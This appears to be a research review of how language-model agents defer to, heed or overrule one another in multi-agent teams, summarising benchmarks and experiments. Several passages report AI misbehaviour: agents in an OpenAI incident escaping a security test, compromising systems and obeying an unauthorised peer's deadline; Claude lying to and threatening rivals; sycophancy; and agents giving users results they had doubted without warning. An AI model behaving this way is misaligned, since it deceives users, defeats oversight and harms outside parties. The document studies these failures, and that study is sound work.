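In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) also found that flat teams did better than hierarchical ones, this time on questions with known answers. They used four small models on two tests each of common-sense reasoning and social judgment. In flat teams, every agent answered the question, read the others' answers and then voted. In hierarchical teams, a leader gave each agent separate instructions and made the final decision, which could go against the majority.

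Flat teams were more accurate in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task. The researchers report an average advantage of 5.26 percentage points, although their accuracy figures for the 16 combinations imply about 8. When they tested each task separately, the advantage was statistically significant only for the two common-sense tasks.

Deference is only one possible reason for this gap. A vote can outperform a single decision-maker even if nobody defers, and a leader's instructions can misdirect agents. Agachan and colleagues changed much less between their two kinds of team, so their experiment gives better evidence about authority itself, though only for one kind of report. They also cite research on OrgAgent, a system with several layers of authority, in which hierarchy improved reading comprehension and answers to multi-step questions.

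### Why people and models keep quiet

People often stay silent because speaking up could harm them. A first officer may worry about his career, and an Israeli soldier who reported activity at the Gaza border was threatened with a court martial. A worker agent has no career to protect and usually stops running once it has delivered its report. In Agachan and colleagues' teams, a writer that ignored the manager would have suffered no penalty, yet the writers still softened their claims. Fear of punishment therefore cannot be the main reason models go along with a lead agent.

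Training is a more likely cause. Developers train models to follow instructions and to produce answers that people rate highly, which can also teach the models to agree with whoever corrects them. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and Agachan and colleagues think it explains the hedging. A captain can make a crew more or less afraid by how he treats them, but a worker agent has the same trained habits on every team, however the lead agent behaves.

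An incident at OpenAI suggests that training for teamwork can also contribute to deference. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and compromised systems belonging to the company and to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, OpenAI believes that training agents to work as subagents under an orchestrator played an important role in making them defer to other agents.

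OpenAI's own summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes the agents' unauthorised communication to habits carried over from multi-agent training, but lists their adoption of one another's goals as a separate problem. It says the agents "did not consistently distrust" goals that other agents passed to them. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

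One agent recognised that it should not take a harmful action against an outside company, and paused. Another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

Other agents in the same incident refused to take part, and some argued against particular steps, so the training did not make deference inevitable. Anderson also points out that the agents that joined in may already have been looking for ways to cheat on their tasks. Other agents' messages may then have given them a justification for doing so.

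The lead agent's control over information has no close equivalent in a cockpit, where both pilots see the same instruments. If a worker's instruction contains a false date and its search finds nothing that contradicts the date, the worker has no reason to object, so making it more willing to object would not help.

A narrow assignment can also discourage a worker from asking questions. Huang and colleagues found that agents with fixed roles tended to continue their own tasks even when the instructions were ambiguous or circumstances had changed. They did worst when an assignment was partly clear. They could follow a very clear assignment, and they adapted when it was very vague, but partial instructions interfered with their attempts to adapt.

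People and models share one reason for going along with others, which is that another person's view can be good evidence. Some of Asch's participants concluded that the majority must be right, and an agent told that a clinician is highly experienced has some reason to give that clinician's advice more weight. It is hard to make agents resist bad instructions without also making them resist good ones or treat other agents as enemies. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, the model lied to and threatened its rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training combined with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of a later model.

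## Do lead agents act on what their workers report?

Lead agents usually reject a worker's factual error when they can check it against a reliable record. They do much worse when they have to judge the quality of conflicting reports, and they often pass on a finding without its caveats. Researchers have measured this step, called heeding, on its own by writing the workers' reports themselves. In most of these experiments, the reports conflict with one another. None of the main experiments has a worker tell a lead agent that the lead agent's own plan is wrong.

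### Reports written in advance

If a lead agent adopts a plan that three of its four workers recommend, it may have weighed their arguments or merely counted how many workers favored the plan. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, built a benchmark to tell the two apart. They called it RI-Bench, where "RI" stands for role integrity, meaning that an agent carries out the duties of its role. They fixed the workers' material in advance, changed one property of it while keeping the rest of the case the same, and observed whether and how the lead agent's decision changed.

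The cases come from three institutions in which a senior person must assess or report other people's evidence. A US Supreme Court judge must verify what lawyers assert, a chair at a scientific conference must weigh reviewers' arguments, and the chair of a British parliamentary committee must relay what witnesses said. Eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, played these roles in 12,392 runs. Half of the prompts gave only the role and the task, and the other half also listed the role's duties. The agents could open every file in the case and typically did.

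| Duty | What counts as a failure | Plain prompt (range across models) | Duties listed (range across models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | The ruling states a planted error as fact | 3% (0–7%) | 3% (0–7%) |
| Weigh | The decision follows a majority of generic reviews | 48% (20–71%) | 28% (19–36%) |
| Relay | The report cites a claim without either of its limitations | 47% (20–65%) | 33% (20–61%) |

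General ability did not predict these results well. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models on an independent capability index, but last on average across the three duties under the plain prompt.

### Checking a fact

In the court cases, the researchers altered one procedural fact in one side's arguments, such as what the lower court had decided, and left the official record correct. The lead agent repeated the false version as fact in 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9%. The true figure may be lower, because a language model labelled the rulings, and when three people checked a sample, their majority agreed with only 5 of the 15 it had marked as repeating the error.

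Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a low rate does not prove the agents checked the record. These are real Supreme Court cases, so a model may have remembered what the lower court decided.

Lead agents make this kind of mistake far more often when they have nothing to check against. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) had lead agents ask a worker for five-sentence summaries of documents, without giving them the source text. The researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one, such as the wrong mechanism in a summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models. Across 14 models, lead agents repeated the false claim in 40.1% of cases on average. In a harder test with questions about long documents, they adopted the worker's false answer 94.7% of the time, and almost as often on questions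 they had answered correctly without the worker.

The two studies used different models and tasks, so access to the record may not explain the whole difference between 2.9% and 40.1%. Yang and colleagues also found that agents sometimes questioned a false result, and even stated the correct value, in their reasoning, but still gave the user the false one and rarely warned the user about it. Stojanovska and colleagues' lead agent made the opposite mistake when it trusted its memory over a worker that had correctly dated a novel.

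Listing the judge's duties did not reduce the error rate, which was already low, but it raised the share of rulings that named the lawyer's mistake and rejected it from 9% to 25%, and for Claude Opus 5 from 53% to 84%. Most of the other rulings stated the correct fact without mentioning the mistake. If a lead agent does this in a team, the worker's false report stays uncorrected for any other agent that reads it later.

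### Three generic reviewers against one specific one

At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, reviewers score each paper, an area chair recommends a decision and a program chair makes it. Xie and colleagues took 118 real submissions and had a model write new reviews of them. Some reviews were specific and discussed the paper's contents, while others were generic and used stock phrases that would fit many papers. In the difficult version of each case, three generic reviewers argued against the conference's actual decision and one specific reviewer argued for it.

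Under the plain prompt, the final decision followed the majority of generic reviewers in 457 of 944 cases, or 48%. Claude Opus 5 did so 20% of the time and GLM-5.3 71%. In an easier version, where a majority of specific reviewers backed the conference's decision and a lone generic reviewer opposed it, the models followed the majority 99% of the time.

The 48% overstates how much the majority influenced the models, because a model might reach the same view from the paper alone. When the researchers gave each model the paper without any reviews, the models disagreed with the conference in 31% of cases, so the generic majority and the rest of the review package added 17 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 disagreed with the conference 20% of the time with or without the reviews. GLM-5.3 disagreed 25% of the time without the reviews and 71% with them, which suggests that it often gave up its own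 reading of the paper.

Further tests showed that the models could recognise a better argument. When two reviewers with specific arguments faced two with generic ones, the models sided with the specific pair more often than their reading of the paper alone would predict, whichever way that pair argued. But this preference weakened as the generic side's majority grew. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, 28% of decisions followed the generic side when it outnumbered the specific reviewer two to one, and 62% did at four to one. Removing the numerical scores made little difference, so the models were responding to how many reviews took each side rather than averaging the scores.

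Some of the decisions to follow the majority that count as failures may have been reasonable. Conferences accept weak papers and reject good ones, so Xie and colleagues use the historical decision only to decide which way the reviews should point. They had two people with machine-learning expertise check the reviews of four papers. Both found the specific reviewer's individual points accurate more often than those of a generic reviewer. Yet one judged the majority's side better supported on all four papers, and the other on three. Four papers are too few to settle the matter. The comparison with the paper alone is more reliable because it measures how far the reviews moved a model, whether or not the conference was right.

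Listing the chairs' duties reduced how often the models followed the majority, from 48% to 28%. In the easier version, it also reduced agreement with the specific majority from 99% to 91%. The reminder therefore made the models more resistant to majorities in general, not just to poorly argued ones.

The value of that exchange depends on how often the majority is wrong. Suppose the conference's decisions were all correct. The reminder would then correct about 20 decisions in every 100 cases with a misleading majority and introduce about 8 errors in every 100 cases with a sound one. It would do more good than harm only if misleading majorities made up more than about 29% of cases (8 ÷ 28). If the workers are usually right, telling the lead agent to resist them could make the team worse.

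### A second reviewer above the first

In RI-Bench, the program chair read the area chair's recommendation along with the paper, the reviews and the authors' reply. Its decision matched the recommendation in 933 of the 944 difficult cases. Even when its prompt told it to overrule a recommendation that merely counted votes, it agreed in 891 of 939 cases. One model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, accounted for 28 of the 48 disagreements.

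The second reviewer therefore added almost nothing, but this doesn't prove that it deferred to the first. Both agents saw the same evidence, so the second might have made the same decision without seeing the first's recommendation. To find out, researchers would have to hide the recommendation from some of the program chairs.

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports a similar result from an attack on a team of five agents. The agents read a feed of evidence meant to make them believe false rumours. They accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours by majority vote, depending on the model. A judge that could read the original feed and all five reports, including their reasoning, still accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. As with Israel's five intelligence bodies before October 2023, another reader of the same material was likely to make the same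 mistake.

### Caveats that disappear

A worker with doubts may add a caveat instead of objecting. In the car-plant example, a worker might report that unemployment rose after the closure but that the pandemic began in the same year. That caveat is the only sign that the closure may not have caused the rise.

RI-Bench tests this with 120 parliamentary inquiries. In each one, the researchers chose a central claim from two opposing witnesses and attached two limitations to it, such as a small sample or a result that applied only to one region. Under the plain prompt, lead agents cited 46% of these claims and dropped both limitations from 47% of those they cited. Listing the chair's duties in the prompt reduced the second figure to 33%. The improvement was almost as large among the 723 claims that agents cited under both prompts, so it did not come only from citing different claims.

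These rates are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often caveats are lost. Three people who labelled a sample of the reports disagreed widely about when a caveat had been lost, and the rates based on their labels ranged from 14% to 85%.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) explains why the loss matters. When an agent passes on a result, it also passes on responsibility for acting on it, but it may not pass on any doubts about it. The next agent then has no reason to check. Vague hedges, like the "may" and "could" that writers added when a manager demanded revisions, are a poor substitute for specific doubts because they don't tell the reader what might be wrong.

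### Knowing who the expert is

A lead agent could in principle decide how to weigh its workers' reports by finding out which worker knows most. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use that knowledge when they have it. Their teams had no leader, so the experiments show how members listen to one another.

In one set of tasks, teams of four ranked items by their usefulness after a disaster, such as a crash on the Moon, or ranked candidates in a student election. One member, the expert, received all the information needed for the correct ranking. The researchers measured error by adding up how many places each item was from its correct position. Even when the prompt identified the expert and pressed the others to defer, the teams' error was 59% to 82% higher than that of the expert working alone. Identifying the expert clearly reduced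 the gap in only one of the three tasks.

Judging from the transcripts, teams seem to fall short of their expert because members compromise instead of deferring. In the Moon task, the expert gave reasons for not moving a heating unit up the list. Another agent said the expert had made valid points, then proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise. If an expert correctly ranks an item twelfth and three colleagues rank it fourth, averaging puts it sixth, six places off. In two of the tasks, teams did significantly worse when members compromised more and better when they deferred to the expert. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert. According to Pappu and colleagues, human teams usually match their best member once they know who it is.

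These tasks used small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also tested teams of stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on five benchmarks where the strongest model varied from question to question. The hardest was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Teams answered 29% of these correctly without being told which member was strongest on each question, and 35% when told. At least one member had the right answer 46.5% of the time.

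Teams that were not told who the expert was had a loss of up to 37.6%, and the same calculation gives about 25% for teams that were told. The paper's summary mistakenly describes the 37.6% as the loss "even when explicitly told who the expert is". Across the five benchmarks, identifying the strongest member closed a little under half of the gap, so finding the expert mattered nearly as much as listening to it on these tests.

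Compromise also limits the harm a bad member can do. When the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, results hardly suffered. Averaging dilutes a saboteur's influence along with an expert's. A team that obeyed whoever it believed to be the expert would lose that protection.

### Judging a worker by its label

Lead agents often see labels that give a worker's model, model family or price tier. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these labels affect which workers a lead agent asks and believes. The researchers secretly gave one of four workers a risky goal, such as following the instructions hidden in a malicious web page, while the other three served the user. They varied the labels, some of which were false, over 1,890 tasks and 27,826 valid runs.

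When the display reversed the labels showing which workers belonged to the lead agent's own family, the lead agent obtained the risky worker's response in 74.6% of tasks, up from 25.9% with true labels. The share of tasks in which that response determined what the team did rose much less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. Family labels therefore seem to affect whom a lead agent consults more than whose advice the team follows. In the printed examples, however, the set of models behind the labels also changed. If the averages mix the two changes, the labels may not account for all of the increase.

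Lead agents often failed to act on good advice from their workers. In tasks where they consulted all four workers and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available 84.0% of the time but decided the outcome only 25.0% of the time. Lead agents still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases on average when another worker contradicted it, with a range of 48% to 100% across 16 combinations of model and software.

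That 72.0% covers only the runs in which workers contradicted each other. When lead agents could choose how many workers to consult, no response contradicted another in 73.2% of tasks, so the lead agents had no disagreement to act on. Timing also mattered when all four workers were consulted. Risky advice spread in 13.4% of tasks if the lead agent corrected course before anyone had acted, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards.

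A correction also worked better when it came from a different model family. The lead agent still preferred the risky response in 3.3% of those cases, compared with 24.0% when the correction came from the same family. The lead agent may have reasonably treated an unrelated model as a more independent check, but the experiment does not show what caused the difference.

Mao and colleagues tested hiding the labels and certifying them as genuine, with MiniMax-M3 as the lead agent in three software frameworks. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, but it reduced the harm left at the end of a task in only one framework. Certifying the labels increased that harm in all three. A certificate proves which model wrote a report, but a lead agent can easily mistake this for evidence that the report is sound.

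### What moderators get wrong

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) investigated why 3,211 discussions between agents failed. Some teams had a supervisor that questioned and guided the other agents, while others had a moderator that chose an answer only if the group could not agree. Using automated labelling, the researchers found a "moderator or hierarchy failure" in 1,379 discussions, or 42.9%.

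That category is broader than its name suggests. It includes 856 discussions with unstable coordination, in which the group drifted or kept changing its answer. Two other groups are more relevant to whether lead agents act on reports. In 348 discussions, oversight was weak, such as when a supervisor failed to ask about an unresolved disagreement. In 219, the moderator, supervisor or final step chose or produced the wrong answer despite what the agents had said. These two groups may overlap, so together they make up at most about 18% of the failures.

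Moderator failures were also much less common in successful discussions (12.0%) than in failed ones from the same kinds of task (42.5%). However, the researchers used different labelling instructions for the two sets, and those for failed discussions told the model to explain what had gone wrong. A more direct comparison matched teams with and without a hierarchy on the same questions. The hierarchy made groups switch back and forth less often, but they failed just as often overall.

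### One liar among four scouts

A lead agent that always deferred to its workers would correct more of its own errors but also adopt more of theirs. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to distinguish good reports from bad ones. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see, so it relied on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any of them might be unreliable.

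Because the reports overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict what an honest scout had reported. Ignoring a scout once two others had contradicted it was a better strategy than simply trusting everyone. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. Newer models generally did better.

Anthropic argues that developers cannot fix both gullibility and ignored dissent by making a model more or less trusting overall, because reducing one problem this way worsens the other. Suppose a lead agent's plan is wrong in 20 of 100 tasks, and its workers object to 16 of the wrong plans and 8 of the sound ones. Heeding an objection always fixes a wrong plan and ruins a sound one. An agent that heeds every objection ends with 12 bad plans, and one that heeds a random half of them averages 16. An agent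 that heeds 14 of the valid objections and one of the mistaken ones ends with 7.

The agent in Anthropic's experiment could find the liar only because several scouts reported on the same things. An orchestrator-worker system usually gives each worker a different part of the task, so there may be no other report that contradicts a false one.

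## When does voiced dissent correct a team of language models?

Discussion can correct a wrong majority in a team of language models if enough of the agents that disagree say so, and if agents that change their answers usually move towards the right one. On ordinary test questions, though, letting agents discuss has worked little or no better than choosing their most common first answer. Discussion could help more when each agent holds a fact that the others need, but most of the models tested shared too few of those facts.

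### Discussion against a plain vote

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revise their own over a few rounds. The most common final answer wins. A plain vote skips the discussion and picks the most common of the separate answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two methods on seven sets of questions, using teams of five copies of a small model. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 models and gave the vote nine separate answers, as many as three agents write in three rounds of debate. The table gives average accuracy, and the debate figures from *Debate or Vote* are for two rounds.

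| Experiment | One agent | Discussion | Plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.3% | 72.4% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 23 models | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Nearly all of the vote's lead with Qwen comes from a test of simple arithmetic, on which the vote scored 99% and discussion 76%. On the other six tests, Qwen averaged 73.2% with the vote and 73.4% with discussion, which I would call a tie. But discussion used 3.4 times as many tokens in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, because agents had to reread their peers' answers in every round.

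The arrangement most like an orchestrator-worker system, in which a central agent combined the others' answers in each round, did worst. Both of the models Choi and colleagues tested scored lower on average in this arrangement than a single agent working alone. The central agent was another copy of the same small model, so a stronger lead agent might have done better.

Choi and colleagues also offer a theory of why discussion adds so little. An agent's belief is like an urn in which 60% of the balls stand for the right answer, and each answer it reads from a peer adds a ball for that answer. If its peers are also right 60% of the time, the expected share stays at 60%, although individual discussions drift towards the right answer or away from it. Voting does improve on 60%, because five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time will have a correct majority about 68% of the time.

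In this theory, a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a 2025 theory by Hu and colleagues, who proved that discussion can beat the first vote under certain conditions. To show how much favouring right answers could help, Choi and colleagues prevented any agent that reached the right answer from changing it. Average accuracy with Qwen rose to about 83%, but a real system can't apply this rule without already having the right answer. When they used the majority's answer as a guide instead, accuracy reached at most 76.3%, slightly below the plain vote.

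Agents do correct one another. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, agents switched from wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse, and nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange of answers. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. Even so, the mixed teams scored about one percentage point lower than a vote over nine answers from the same models.

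Discussion also makes agreement less informative. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of three agents. One group debated, while agents in the other reconsidered their own answers for the same number of rounds without seeing anyone else's. Debate improved on the first vote by about one point or less, but it produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 points more often than separate reconsideration did. By the paper's measure, three agents that debated for many rounds were worth little more than one independent opinion.

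A record of the discussion may not show why an agent changed its answer. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents after they had read their peers' answers but before they had written anything. Among the Qwen agents that later changed their answers, 65% had already settled on the new one, compared with 22% of those that changed after reconsidering alone. Much of the reasoning that agents wrote after reading their peers' answers apparently justified a choice they had already made.

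In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found that teams of ten small models often answered wrongly even when at least one agent had the right answer. The share of problems on which at least one agent was right exceeded the team's accuracy by up to 32.3 percentage points. Not all of that gap is recoverable, since at least one of ten agents guessing independently at random among four options would be right 94% of the time.

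### How withheld dissent locks in a mistake

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, try to explain why discussion helps some teams and not others. In their mathematical model, each agent has a private belief, which is either right or wrong, and makes a public statement in every round. It also sees the statements of several other agents. If most of them match its belief, it states that belief. If most of them contradict it, the agent does one of two things:

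- With probability c, the withholding rate, it states the majority's answer. It then comes to believe that answer with probability a, the internalisation rate.
- With probability 1 − c, it states its own belief.

An agent that states its own belief then reconsiders it with probability ρd, where d is the share of the statements it sees that disagree with that belief and ρ sets how readily it responds to disagreement. If it reconsiders, it reaches the right answer with probability r.

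Suppose one agent in a large team is right and nearly everyone else is wrong. Everyone it sees disagrees with it, so d is 1. If it withholds, it still believes the right answer afterwards with probability 1 − a. If it speaks, it may reconsider and switch to the wrong answer, so it stays right with probability 1 − ρ(1 − r).

Speaking also gives it a chance to persuade others. If every agent sees q others, about q agents see its statement. For each of them, one visible statement in q disagrees, so each reconsiders with probability ρ/q and then becomes right with probability r. Across all q of them, the statement wins over ρr agents on average. One right agent therefore leads on average to this many:

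c(1 − a) + (1 − c)[1 − ρ(1 − r) + ρr]

The net correction g is the rate at which reconsidering makes agents right minus the rate at which it makes them wrong. That is ρr − ρ(1 − r), or ρ(2r − 1), and it simplifies the expression to a growth factor:

growth factor = 1 − ca + (1 − c)g

The correct minority grows if this exceeds 1, which happens when (1 − c)g is greater than ca. Voiced dissent must win over more agents than withholding loses. Solving for c gives the critical withholding rate:

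c* = g / (g + a)

If ρ = 1, r = 0.8 and a = 0.5, then g is 0.6 and the threshold c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If agents withhold 40% of the time, the factor is 1 − 0.20 + 0.36 = 1.16, so the correct minority grows by 16% a round. If they withhold 70% of the time, the factor is 1 − 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.83, and the minority dies out. This calculation assumes that agents speak and persuade in the same round. In the full equations, other agents read a statement one round later, which changes the factors to about 1.11 and 0.87 but does not change the threshold.

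Withholding does lasting harm only if agents come to believe what they say. If they never do (a = 0), c* is 1, so a team can recover at any withholding rate below 100%. If r is 0.5, reconsidering is no better than a coin toss and g is zero, so even the accuracy of a team that never withholds stays the same on average, as in Choi and colleagues' theory.

The formula also shows why telling agents to speak up may not be enough. If a is still 0.5 but agents rarely respond well to dissent, so that g is only 0.1, the critical rate falls to about 0.17. A team that cut its withholding from 40% to 20% would still be above that rate and would fail to recover. The same problem arises when a first officer is trained to speak up but the captain keeps ignoring him.

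The threshold c* exists only if each agent sees at least three others. A lone correct statement is then always outvoted, so agents that conform can only spread the error. An agent that sees just one other treats that agent's statement as the majority, so conformity can spread the right answer as easily as the wrong one. c* therefore does not apply to a worker that hears only from its lead agent. The model also has no leader and assumes that agents keep exchanging answers, whereas a worker often reports once and stops. The model better fits workers that read one another's reports, for example on a shared message board.

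### A hiring panel of language models

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on nine language models with a hidden profile like those given to human groups. Five agents on a hiring panel chose between two candidates by counting equally important positive findings. The shared briefing listed three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents also had private notes that brought their totals to four for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger. Up to three informed agents had enough notes to count five for the stronger candidate and four for the weaker.

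The panel talked for three rounds. In each round, each agent published a recommendation and could reveal one of its notes. The researchers also asked each agent for a private answer that nobody else would see. They counted an agent as withholding if its previous private answer had opposed the visible majority but it now publicly gave the majority's answer.

Some teams received no further instruction. Others were told to answer honestly, because "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement." A third set was told to avoid friction, defer to the group unless certain, and expect to be judged on cohesion as well as correctness. Withholding rose with the pressure to agree. Across 45 combinations of model, instruction and reasoning setting, discussion added less to a team's accuracy the further the team's withholding rate was above its critical rate.

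The measured withholding rate overstates how often agents withheld dissent, because it also counts agents that new evidence had persuaded. For models that reason before answering, the shared evidence and the agent's current private answer both supported the majority in most rounds counted as withholding. Clear gaps between public and private answers appeared mainly in GPT-4o-mini and when agents were instructed to value cohesion.

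The researchers also controlled withholding in four models to test whether it causes the loss. In one condition, they replaced every public answer with the visible majority's answer, and discussion then added almost nothing. That result is close to guaranteed, since they scored the team on those public answers. In the more informative condition, they replaced every public answer with the agent's private one. This increased the gain only for GPT-4o-mini, as they had predicted, because the other three models already gave much the same answers in public as in private. A rule that makes agents state their private answers will therefore do little for models that already do so.

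Switching reasoning off increased the gain from discussion in all six models the researchers tried it on, although they could only turn Gemini 3.8 Flash down to its lowest setting. With reasoning on, agents adopted the majority's answer privately as well as publicly at least as often as with it off, and net correction was lower. They also tended to share notes that supported their own choice and withhold those that would have corrected the team.

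GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that does not reason before answering, revealed more of the decisive notes but used them less well. A team's accuracy was roughly the chance that it shared enough evidence multiplied by the chance that it then answered correctly. In a hypothetical example, a team that shares enough evidence 60% of the time and then answers correctly 50% of the time is right in 30% of cases, slightly more than the 27% for a team with rates of 30% and 90%. But the hiring task requires little more than counting, so these results are weak evidence for turning reasoning off on harder tasks.

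The researchers repeated the test on three other benchmarks. The gain again fell as withholding rose above the critical rate on HiddenBench, a collection of hidden-profile tasks, and on MedEInst, which tests medical diagnosis, but the pattern was unclear on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several documents. Agents withheld least on HiddenBench, where each private clue rules out an option, and most on MedEInst, where most private clues are neutral. An agent with only a weak clue has less reason to contradict the majority, so some apparent conformity may be sensible caution.

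The model ranks teams better than it predicts their results. It underestimates how often teams recover from a wrong majority because it tracks agents' answers but not the facts they share. An agent that reveals a decisive note can change minds even if its recommendation is outvoted. The model is also weak because, in most settings, agents' tendency to reconsider did not rise in proportion to the dissent they saw. I would therefore use c* to understand how a team can fail, but not to certify that a particular team is safe.

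### Facts that only one agent holds

Agents answering an ordinary test question all have the same information, so discussion can improve only their reasoning. In a hidden profile task, where each agent has some facts the others lack, discussion can also supply missing facts, so its advantage over voting should be largest in these tasks.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built HiddenBench to test this in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one of its 65 tasks, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All four know that two towns have supplies or shelter and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill. One agent also knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge to the first town, and another knows that a dam is about to release more water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the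 tunnel to the second town, and the fourth knows that a huge fire is blocking the truck. Only the hill, which people can still reach by road, is safe.

Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. People also did three of the tasks. Human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 23.3% and 73.3%, so it reasoned better than people when given all the facts but was worse at pooling facts in a group.

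The researchers made every agent disclose all its information in the first round to test whether agents were failing to share facts or failing to use them. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. Instructing GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information was less effective, with accuracy reaching only 46.7% in a test on the three original tasks.

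A short procedure worked much better than that instruction. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Accuracy on the 18 tasks rose to between 73% and 80% in three models that had started below 18%. The true improvement may be smaller, because those starting figures look unusually low. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 55% across all 65 tasks. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of sharing facts from that of criticising the leading option.

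Criticism by itself had mixed effects. Telling one agent in four to be adversarial raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but it reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Gemini's groups had been pooling their facts well on those tasks, and the adversary apparently disrupted that pooling.

Larger groups gained less from discussion. It improved GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. The researchers used only five tasks for each group size above four, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they give developers reason not to assume that adding agents will bring out more facts.

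A controller can decide who should speak next instead of following a fixed procedure, and a lead agent could do this job. In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), agents reported after every message how likely they thought each option was. The controller then asked one of them to challenge the leading option, explain a disagreement or supply a new fact. It called on the agent whose estimates differed most from the group's average for a challenge or an explanation, and on the agent that had spoken least for a new fact. It treated agreement as premature if the group became more than 70% confident early on and the latest message had added little evidence.

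In tests with 12 models, this method was more accurate than fixed or unstructured discussion, and some teams outperformed agents that had all the facts from the start. However, it takes a lot of computation because the system tries every possible request before choosing one. Its statistical guarantee covers only how well a request scores on measures such as disagreement and repetition, not whether the final answer is right.

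More capable models may need less help. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model in which groups of four Claude agents discussed two options in a hidden profile task and then voted. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models chose it 17% to 36% of the time, although single agents with all the facts scored close to 100%. Random choice would have been right half the time, so the misleading shared facts appear to have led most of these groups to the wrong option.

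Anthropic found that groups did better when the model was more generally capable, but Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. Both findings may be right for the models tested. Mythos 5's result shows that the failure is not inherent in language models, but its groups still missed the better option about 15% of the time, while a single fully informed agent would almost never have missed it.

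### When to overrule a majority

If agents still disagree after a discussion, someone has to decide whether the minority is right. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,754 discussions among three agents from different companies. The agents ended split two against one in 686 of them, and the lone agent was right in 175 of those splits (25.5%). Always siding with the minority would have reduced accuracy by 19 percentage points. A system therefore needs good evidence that the minority is more likely to be right than the majority before overruling the majority.

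The researchers first asked GPT-4o to read each discussion and choose an answer. It overruled the majority correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 points. They suggest that GPT-4o shared the agents' blind spots. A lead agent that settles disagreements among similar models could have the same problem.

They then trained a small statistical classifier on how the agents had argued. Its inputs included whether the minority had kept its position, whether each side had added new arguments, and how often agents had endorsed each side's reasoning. The classifier overruled the majority only 48 times, 39 of them correctly, and raised accuracy from 74.3% to about 76.0%. Some inputs came from GPT-4o's assessment of the reasoning. Without those inputs, the classifier still made 32 correct changes and 7 wrong ones.

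The gain may be smaller on new questions, because the researchers set the classifier's caution separately for each of six question sets, using results from those same sets. With one setting for all six, the gain fell to 1.08 points. The classifier also has to be trained on past discussions with known answers, which a team working on a new kind of task won't have.

It worked best where an agent could point to a definite error. On school mathematics problems, all 11 of its changes were correct, and the researchers found that a minority agent was often recognizable because it added a calculation or identified the majority's mistake. On commonsense questions, where several answers can sound plausible, only three of its five changes were correct.

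## Can a language model be assigned to disagree?

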